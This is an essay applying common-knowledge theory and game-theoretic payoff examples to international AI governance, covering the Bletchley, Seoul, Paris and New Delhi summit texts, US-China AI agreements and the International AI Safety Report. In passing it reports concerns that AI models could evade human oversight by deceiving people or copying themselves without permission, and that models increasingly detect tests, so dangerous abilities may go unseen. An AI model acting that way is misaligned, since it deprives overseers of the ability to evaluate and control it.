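# Shared scientific assessments as common knowledge in international AI governance

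## What common knowledge is and why governments may need it

International efforts to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have so far produced many public statements and few binding rules. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in 2023. Scientists from many countries wrote the International AI Safety Report, published in 2025 with a second edition in 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do. None of these documents obliges a state to slow or stop AI development.

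A government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous may keep racing to build it because it doubts that its rivals agree, and its rivals may be in the same position. A public statement could remove that doubt. Philosophers would say that these governments lack common knowledge, as would game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose. The documents use the phrase "shared understanding", so reading them in terms of common knowledge is an interpretation.

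### Private, mutual and common knowledge

A party has private knowledge of a fact when it knows the fact but has no idea whether anyone else does. A group has mutual knowledge when every member knows the fact, even if none of them knows that the others do. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, each perhaps thinking that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

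Announcing what everyone already knew can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same entry, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each sees only the other's face, so both know that at least one diner is messy, but neither wipes their own face. The cook then announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring, because each sees that the other is messy and the cook might mean only that diner. But a diner who saw a clean face would have known the messy face was their own and wiped it at the first ring. Since neither did, each works out that their own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. This reasoning could not start before the announcement, because each diner had to allow that the other saw a clean face and did not know that anyone was messy.

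In symbols, let E(F) stand for "everyone knows F". Mutual knowledge of F is just E(F). Common knowledge is the whole series:

C(F) = E(F) and E(E(F)) and E(E(E(F))) and so on.

No one can think an endless series of thoughts, so the definition needs a finite substitute. The philosopher David Lewis offered one in *Convention* (1969), starting from a state of affairs that is open to all, such as a person speaking in a room. Everyone present has reason to believe that it holds, and it gives each of them reason to believe both that all the others have reason to believe this and that the fact in question is true. If the people share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they do, every level of the series follows. Lewis required only reasons to believe, which people can have without working through them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later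 thought the word "knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that what is commonly "known" is true.

A joint statement about AI could spread a mistaken estimate of the danger as effectively as a correct one. Two governments that judge the same evidence by different standards will not gain common knowledge from it, however public it is.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge in terms of the possible states of the world and which of them each party cannot tell apart. Suppose there are three states. In state 1, AI is dangerous and governments A and B both know it. In state 2, AI is dangerous but only A knows. In state 3, AI is safe and again only A knows. A cannot tell state 1 from state 2 because it cannot see what B knows, and B cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Under Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached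 from the true one by moving, as many times as needed, between states that one of the parties cannot tell apart. If state 1 is the true one, both governments know about the danger. But A cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2 B could not rule out state 3, where AI is safe, so the danger is not common knowledge. If A and B watch each other learn of the danger, A can rule out state 2, and the danger becomes common knowledge.

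An event creates common knowledge when its witnesses can also see one another witnessing it. In an example from *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism through a gap in the curtains have only private knowledge of it. Publication does not guarantee common knowledge either. *Beyond unison*, a paper about making music together, distinguishes common knowledge from information that everyone could perceive and from information that each person knows the others did perceive. A report on a website is available to every government, but they cannot tell from this who has read it.

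People seem to grasp much of this without any theory. De Freitas and colleagues gave participants stories in which two characters learn of an event such as a car crash, and asked how sure they were about what each character believed about the other's beliefs. When the two had seen the crash in each other's presence, average confidence was 87.7% for knowledge of the crash itself and 72.5% for a belief nested six levels deep. Confidence in nested beliefs was far lower when one character had learned of the crash without the other knowing. But in 23.3% of those one-sided cases, participants wrongly judged that beliefs of any depth were justified. An official could make the same mistake about a foreign counterpart.

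### Two governments that may race

An example with invented numbers shows why a government should care what another government knows. Two governments each choose to restrain AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If either or both race, there is also a chance *q* of a catastrophe that lowers each government's payoff by 10, so each expected payoff falls by 10*q*.

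| Choices | Payoffs at any *q* | At *q* = 0 | At *q* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| One races, the other restrains | 5 − 10*q* and −10*q* | 5 and 0 | 3 and −2 |
| Both race | 2 − 10*q* each | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

When *q* = 0, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other side shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they showed restraint. Common knowledge doesn't help, because it only lets each side foresee that the other will race.

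Once *q* is above 0.1, racing alone brings less than 4, and a government that is sure of the other's restraint would rather restrain too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag together provided nobody wanders off after a hare. How sure must a government be? Let *r* be the probability it gives to the other restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*r* − 10*q*(1 − *r*), and racing is worth 5*r* + 2(1 − *r*) − 10*q*. Restraint is at least as good when

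*r* ≥ 2/(1 + 10*q*).

At *q* = 0.1 the bar is 1, so only certainty meets it. At *q* = 0.2 the bar is 2/3, and at *q* = 0.5 it is 1/3.

Now suppose both governments believe *q* is 0.2, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other believes this and a 50% chance that the other considers racing safe. A government that considers racing safe will race, so neither can put the chance of the other's restraint at more than 50%, which is below 2/3. At 50%, restraint is worth 1 and racing is worth 1.5. Both therefore race and end up with 0, even though each privately holds the belief that makes mutual restraint the best outcome for both.

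The two governments could meet, examine the same evidence, and each acknowledge the danger in front of the other. Suppose each then gives a 90% chance that the other believes *q* is 0.2, and can see that the other has become equally confident. If they expect a government that believes in the danger to restrain, restraint is now worth 3.4 and racing 2.7, even though neither has changed its own view of AI.

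However, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it alone. A government convinced that the other will race gets −2 from restraint and 0 from racing, so it races even if the danger is common knowledge. In this example that holds at every value of *q*, because one racer is enough to bring on the catastrophe and a second adds no danger. (If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2, restraint would be the better choice even against a racer.) Mutual restraint is better for both governments, but as *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* points out about the stag hunt, the principle that players choose the better equilibrium describes their behavior without explaining it. A public event makes restraint possible, but something else, such as a treaty or an established habit, may be needed to make each side expect it.

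*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) describes a similar switch between games. It treats the race to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a prisoner's dilemma that does not ease with time. Overfishing yields less and less as it continues, whereas a lead in AI may grow. The essay allows for one way out, which applies if racers are likely to lose control of what they build. That risk would reduce the gain from racing while others hold back, and move the game towards a stag hunt. For this to help, this estimate of the risk must become common knowledge among those racing.

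This condition is hard to meet because nobody can observe *q* the way a fishing fleet observes empty nets. A government that puts *q* at 0.05 is still in a prisoner's dilemma, so assurances about its rivals will not change what it does. Each government's beliefs about the others matter only once evidence has raised its own estimate above the threshold.

### Private messages and near-certainty

Governments could also reassure one another privately. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how this can fail badly. Two players face one of two possible games, and only one player learns which. Their computers then exchange automatic confirmations, each of which has a small chance of getting lost.

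The same reasoning applies to the two governments. Suppose A alone finds out whether racing is safe (*q* = 0) or dangerous (*q* = 0.2), and that beforehand, safety was at least as likely as danger. If racing is safe, A sends nothing and races. If it is dangerous, A's computer sends B a warning, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive.

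- B has received nothing. The likeliest explanation is that A sent nothing and is racing, so B races.
- A has sent the warning and received no reply. Either the warning went astray, or it arrived and the reply went astray. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can only go astray if the warning arrived. So A gives a little less than 50% to B's having the warning, and knows that B races without it. The bar is 2/3, and A races.
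- B has the warning, has replied and has heard nothing further. By the same reasoning B thinks it slightly more likely than not that its reply never reached A, in which case A races. So B races.

The same step applies for any number of confirmations. Each government knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet both act as if neither had sent a message. The argument depends on the bar being at least about one half. In the example, the bar drops to one half at *q* = 0.3, and private messages could sustain restraint once *q* is somewhat higher. Public events therefore matter most when both sides take the danger seriously but do not think it overwhelming.

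Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and it is hard to imagine diplomats behaving this way after a hundred confirmations. In theory, though, the failure is fairly robust. A follow-up paper, *Faulty Communication*, shows that it still occurs when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. By that argument, a round of overlapping bilateral summits is no substitute for one meeting that everybody attends.

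No real meeting can produce strict common knowledge, because a delegate may not have been listening or may not have meant what he signed. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with probability. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it at least probability *p*, everyone gives at least probability *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. Much as Lewis had, the paper ties this endless series to a single event. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives at least probability *p* to its having happened. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has occurred that leads everyone to give the fact at least probability *p*. When *p* is 1, common *p*-belief is essentially common knowledge.

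For the two governments, *p* need only reach 2/3. If it is common 2/3-belief that both put *q* at 0.2, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The meeting that left each side 90% sure of the other easily meets this threshold. The electronic mail game does not, because wherever the exchange stops, one party has an unanswered message and thinks it more likely than not that the message never arrived. No event in the game that would reveal the danger is therefore 2/3-evident, and the depth of anyone's knowledge has little to do with this. A somewhat unreliable public meeting can thus support mutual restraint when a very reliable private channel cannot. In philosophy, *Being realistic about common knowledge* (Paternotte, 2011) reached a compatible result: a version of Lewis's account that fits people with limited minds is formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief.

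### What people do in experiments

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested how people act on these differences in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Their four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. They paired participants in an online game as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it.

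The researchers varied how the players learned that cooperation would benefit them. With private knowledge, a messenger told one player, who did not learn whether the partner knew. In one form of shared knowledge, the player also learned that the partner had the news, but the partner did not know that the player had it. In another, the partner knew that the player had the news, but did not know that the player was aware of this. For common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to both players.

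In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas reported that about 15% of people cooperated with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. Pinker's figures, from a 2016 lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, were about 10%, just under half and about 90%. Both sets are round numbers for several experiments, so some difference between them is to be expected. In both accounts, far more people cooperated when they heard the information over the loudspeaker than when they got it in private messages. About half cooperated with only shared knowledge, which suggests that real people are more willing than Rubinstein's players to act without common knowledge.

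In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a different game, where a group must reach a minimum total contribution. They attribute the rise in cooperation to people being less uncertain about what the others will do, which is *r* in the case of the two governments.

Much of this does not apply to states. Thomas called the players' task "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem", and the experiment was designed that way, since a butcher gained nothing by leaving a baker with unsold buns. A government that puts *q* near zero does gain from racing alone. The players also had no reason to dispute what the loudspeaker announced, whereas governments would be hearing a contested estimate of a risk that has not yet come about. Finally, the players were individuals, while a government's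 "belief" is shorthand for the views of leaders, ministries and agencies that disagree with one another. Some of those people will be out of office in a few years, and a minister's signature is mainly evidence of what that minister believes.

Honesty is probably the harder problem. In the experiments, the researchers controlled what the loudspeaker announced, but governments announce their own beliefs. At *q* = 0.2, a government that has already decided to race gets 3 if the other restrains and 0 if the other races, so it has an incentive to sign a statement of concern that it does not mean. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it binds no one and making it does not directly change anyone's payoffs. A signing ceremony can make it common knowledge that every government *said* AI is dangerous. Whether this raises anyone's confidence in the others above 2/3 depends on how reliably a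 signature predicts what a government will do.

### A proposal to rely on common knowledge

Some people have claimed much more for common knowledge than these results support. A 2023 proposal circulated in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, starts from the premise that aligning a superintelligent AI with human values is very difficult or impossible, so the only safe course for now is not to build an uncontrollable one. The usual objection is that nobody could enforce such a ban worldwide. The proposal replies that people often coordinate without much enforcement. For example, drivers stop at red lights partly to avoid a fine, but mostly because they expect other drivers to follow the same rule.

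On this view, the leaders of the main AI companies need to know that continuing the race will probably produce an AI that nobody controls, and each needs to know that the others understand this. The first step would also be to establish that prevention is possible, because a belief that the race is unstoppable can be self-fulfilling. For example, if the two governments each put *r* at 0, both will race, which confirms what each believed about the other.

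The author does not expect common knowledge to be enough. In the author's view, there must be nobody who both wants to build an uncontrollable AI and is able to, so the author also wants regulation, such as tracking the specialised chips that AI needs. Restraint is also harder to secure when more governments are involved. Suppose five governments could race, one racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest, and each government gives every other an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all four others hold back is then 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, just short of the 2/3 that was enough with two governments.

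The author also acknowledges a problem for this idea, which is that many people, companies and governments largely ignore climate change even though a great deal about it is common knowledge. The red light helps to explain why. A driver who runs one may die in the crash, so knowing the rule and knowing that others keep it is enough reason to stop. A country that burns coal keeps the cheap power but shares the damage with the rest of the world, so it can go on burning coal even when the damage is common knowledge. Racing to build AI resembles running the red light only for a government that expects to be hurt badly enough itself, which in the example means a government that puts *q* above 0.1.

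## Joint declarations: Bletchley and the statements that followed

On 1 November 2023 the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and published the Bletchley Declaration, a joint text that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to. The United States and China both agreed to it, and officials from both spoke on the same stage. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said there that "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

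The Bletchley summit came close to a textbook public event. Each delegation watched the others accept the text and knew that the others were watching it do the same. This would have settled any doubt among American officials about whether China's leaders knew that Washington acknowledged the danger. But the summit made it common knowledge only that each government had accepted a particular text, so what it established depends a good deal on the wording.

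### What governments accepted at Bletchley

The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It ends with a list of the countries "represented" and has no signatures, though people usually say that countries signed it. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Most of the declaration's warnings concern "frontier" AI, which mainly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced at the time. The governments acknowledged that such models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might misuse the models, or developers might run into "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, and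 that many of the risks cross borders and call for cooperation.

However, "potential" is a weak word. A government that puts *q*, the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, at 0.01 and one that puts it at 0.5 could both honestly agree to that sentence. In the payoff example, the first would race regardless, while the second would hold back if it trusted its rival enough, and the declaration doesn't show which kind of government a signatory is. It also doesn't say when the danger might arise. The governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible responses.

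The governments were just as careful about what anyone must do. On frontier risks, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each would make its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They wrote that AI developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not limit how fast a country can develop AI, and it does not mention military uses.

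The clause about differing approaches probably helped to bring in so many countries, but it also gave them less reason to expect restraint from one another. In the example, shared concern led to restraint only because each side expected a government that believed in the danger to hold back. At Bletchley, every government publicly reserved the right to carry on even if it believed in the danger.

In a press release, the UK government (2023) described the agreement as "establishing a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks" of frontier AI. The declaration is more modest and lists building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks as future work. Much of that work became the task of the International AI Safety Report, which the summit commissioned.

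### How much a signature proves

Even if the declaration had been much stronger, and each government had announced that it would hold back, the others might still have had reason to doubt it. Robert Aumann, the economist who defined common knowledge in terms of possible states of the world, gave one reason in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. They get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the one playing safe gets 8.

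Before choosing, the players talk and agree to cooperate. A player who is sure that the other will keep the agreement should keep it too, because that brings 9 instead of 8. A player who is less than 7/8 sure will play safe, but still wants the other to cooperate, because playing safe then brings 8 instead of 7. The doubtful player will therefore make the same promise as an honest one, and Aumann concluded that the promise gives no information about what either will do.

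A government that means to race at *q* = 0.2 is in the doubter's position, so it too would sign.

The argument also applies to statements of belief, like those at Bletchley. In the earlier case, each government sees a 50% chance that the other thinks racing is dangerous. We assume that every government that thinks so signs, and will restrain itself if it expects the other to do the same. If all the governments that consider racing safe sign too, a signature leaves the probability at 50%. If only half of them sign, a signature raises it to 2/3, the minimum that restraint requires. So for signatures to make restraint possible, at least half of the governments that consider racing safe would have to refuse to sign. It is hard to believe that half would have refused at Bletchley, where agreeing had almost no drawbacks and staying out would have attracted attention.

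Experiments suggest that talk does more to help people coordinate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had anonymous players play a stag hunt, changing partners between rounds, for points that raised their chances of winning a cash prize. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it made sense only for a player who was at least 80% sure that their partner would make it too.

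Without messages, none of the pairs in the later rounds reached the better outcome. When one player in each pair could first announce a non-binding intention, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 91% did. Two-way messages probably worked better because a player who only sends a message still has to guess whether the partner trusts it. This favours a joint text over a series of speeches by individual governments.

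But this game lacks the feature that Aumann's argument depends on. A player who had decided to play safe got 800 whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton added such a reason in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) and found that agreements became more fragile. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness found that messages worked well even in a game like Aumann's if the players sent them before making their choice, but much less well if they chose first. Governments that had put money and prestige into leading in AI before they came to Bletchley look more like the players who chose first, so their announcements would deserve less trust than those in the 1992 experiment.

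Publicity might discourage governments from lying. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who back down from a public commitment are punished for it at home, which makes the commitment more believable abroad. But voters can only punish a broken promise, and the Bletchley Declaration contains very few promises that a government could break.

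### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed in the next 28 months, and each produced at least one joint text.

| Statement | Endorsed by | United States | China | Strongest wording on danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "broad range of risks" |
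| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | "potential security aspects" |

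The most specific warning came from the ministers at Seoul. In the text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. (Several AI companies made safety commitments of their own at Seoul.)

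China attended the Seoul summit but endorsed neither of its texts. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the reason unclear, and suggests that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as centred on the West. As a result, only one of the two leading AI powers has accepted these summits' clearest description of the danger.

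The positions were reversed at Paris, where China signed and, as ThePrint reported, the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement contained little about danger. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risk they named was to the integrity of information. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

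The two refusals also seem to have had different motives, a difference that a foreign ministry would have missed if it only counted signatures. The US vice president, J.D. Vance, spoke at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety". A British government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

The United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, along with China and the United Kingdom. Reports of the total differ, mainly because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) also gives a total of 88 for 21 February, rising to 91 by 24 February after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala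 joined. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it presumably dates from between those counts. The 91 are therefore 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The declaration did not require any of them to acknowledge danger, and the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in it. One sentence reads like a weaker version of Bletchley's. In 2023, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks. In 2026, they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase "shared understanding" appears in both declarations, but in the 2026 text it refers to how AI could serve humanity.

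In the same week, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Common Dreams (2026) quoted the remark and reported that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration, but it then did. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That could be right, but the declaration's initiatives are voluntary, so a government could support it and still reject global governance without contradicting itself. Other governments can learn almost nothing from the US endorsement about how dangerous the United States thinks AI is.

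Governments may still believe what they accepted in 2023, even though the language has faded. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a series that still runs on informal arrangements, with each host setting the agenda. India wanted to talk about access and development. No later summit text retracts the Bletchley wording, but Britain and the United States have both changed governments since 2023. For a Chinese official judging American intentions in February 2026, Kratsios's speech was better evidence than a document that the Biden administration had approved.

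### The United States and China on their own

Agreements between the two leading AI powers require fewer governments to agree, and some have been more specific. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement is narrow and provides no way to check compliance, but each government can cite the other's own statement of it.

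There was little trust between the two countries before Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Donald Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both sides had in effect arrived at Aumann's argument that anyone who wants to win a race has a reason to tell competitors it is dangerous.

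The visit nevertheless produced two almost identical statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is item seven in the Chinese list, which China Military reprinted as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

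The matching texts make the dialogue's existence common knowledge. However, neither government had to say what it thinks the risks are, and two governments can exchange views that have nothing in common. The incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. It is less promising for reassurance about restraint, since private messages in Rubinstein's electronic mail game fail to create the common knowledge the players need to coordinate.

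Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account did include a line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that line refers to AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

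If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders may well have common knowledge of what they agreed, since each heard the other say it. It is harder for anyone who was not in the room to know what was agreed. Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break a rule about the first but perhaps not a rule about the second. Without a text, an American and a Chinese commander could each follow the agreement as they understood it and conclude that the other was violating it.

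Other governments know even less. They know that an American official described an agreement, but not whether a Chinese official would describe the same one. In 2024 each side put the nuclear rule in its own written account, so a later leader who wanted to abandon it would have to do so openly. But either side could abandon the Shenzhen rule by saying that the talks never reached agreement on it.

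## Scientific reports: the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel

Diplomats negotiated the summit declarations, but the governments at Bletchley also asked for a document written by scientists. The resulting International AI Safety Report describes the dangers of AI in far more detail than any summit text, though no government has had to agree to any of it.

### From mandate to publication

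The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the project. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates between the full editions, because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists them all. Some were academics, such as China's nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others were officials, such as the American nominee, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. An official's comments on a draft probably reflect the ministry's view at least partly, whereas a professor's may reflect only the professor's own.

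The nominees advise on the report but do not write it. A team of more than 30 people drafted the second edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so no nominee had a veto. Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the result.

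| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributing experts | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 29 |
| United States among them | Yes | No |
| China among them | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese AI developer among the reviewers | Yes (Zhipu) | No |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

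The count of 29 comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States is the only country that left, and no country joined.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is mainly about the dangers of the most advanced systems, while the 2025 edition was closer to a general survey of what can go wrong with AI. The change was partly meant to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. It also makes a government's participation in the report slightly more informative.

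Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The 2025 report was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests, so Bengio added a note about it. The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, but newer models could soon handle longer ones.

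### What the contributors agree on

The 2026 edition concludes that "there is a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, which are:

- General-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated.
- The evidence for several of the risks has grown substantially.
- Techniques for managing the risks are improving but are still insufficient.

The contributors still disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and how well current safeguards will work.

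The value of *q*, the chance of catastrophe in the payoff example, depends largely on those disputes. Governments with very different estimates of *q* could therefore accept all three findings, as they could the Bletchley wording. The International AI Safety Report also describes both a stall in progress before 2030 and a dramatic acceleration as plausible, so each government is free to plan for the future it prefers.

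Some of the Report's evidence is more specific. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at detecting tests, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. This evidence could raise a government's estimate of *q*, though the Report does not show whether it has.

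### What a government accepts by nominating an expert

On paper, a government that nominates an expert accepts almost nothing. The Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only", in the words of the 2026 edition, and it endorses no policy. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, the contributors or the governments that supported the work. (The 2025 disclaimer was blunter and left out "necessarily".)

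Participation still makes it common knowledge that each of these governments sent someone to read the drafts. None of them can credibly tell the others that it never heard the evidence, but any of them can say it found the evidence unconvincing.

Ministers went further in their forewords. In the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote that global frameworks for managing AI risk "are still immature". The New Delhi Declaration, a joint text from 89 countries later that month, avoided the word "risk". A minister can evidently acknowledge risk in his own name even when countries will not do so jointly.

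The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio told TIME that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". TIME could not establish whether the officials objected to the content or were retreating from international agreements, and the Commerce Department did not respond to its request for comment.

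Which explanation is right matters a great deal to a Chinese official. If American leaders reject the findings, they probably think *q* is low and will race regardless of what China does. If they only dislike international projects, their estimate of *q* could be high or low. Everyone knows that American officials have read the evidence, but other governments cannot tell what they concluded from it.

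The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, requires more of governments. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates meet to approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. In 2021 they approved the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Delegates from oil-exporting countries accepted that sentence in front of all the other delegations. Any delegation can hold up a sentence, and some do, so letting one through is stronger evidence that a government accepts a finding than joining a ceremony that no government wants to miss.

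This method removes content and takes a long time. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 assessment, complained in an open letter that delegates would approve the summary of that subject only without the passages that made any one government uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75% of the text. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) calls line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". A full IPCC assessment also takes six or seven years. If the governments at Bletchley had ordered an AI report on that schedule, it would arrive around 2030.

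As a compromise, governments could leave the body of the Report to the scientists and approve only a page of core findings each year. The three findings of 2026 would be fairly easy to approve, so approving them would reveal little. Approving a sentence about how likely a catastrophe is would reveal much more, but the scientists do not yet agree on what it should say.

### Why shared evidence may not produce agreement

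Bengio and his colleagues hope that the Report can "establish a common baseline" for decisions. One might expect governments that study the same baseline to reach similar views. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves a theorem that shows what this would require.

Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they gave an event the same probability before either saw any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and revises that probability correctly. Aumann proved that if their new estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if neither person ever shows the other their evidence.

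For example, two governments both think there is a 50% chance that racing would end in catastrophe. Each runs a secret test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Government A's test points to catastrophe, so A raises its estimate to 80%. Government B's test points to safety, so B lowers its estimate to 20%. They tell each other their estimates, and each believes the other. Each can now work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so both governments return to 50%.

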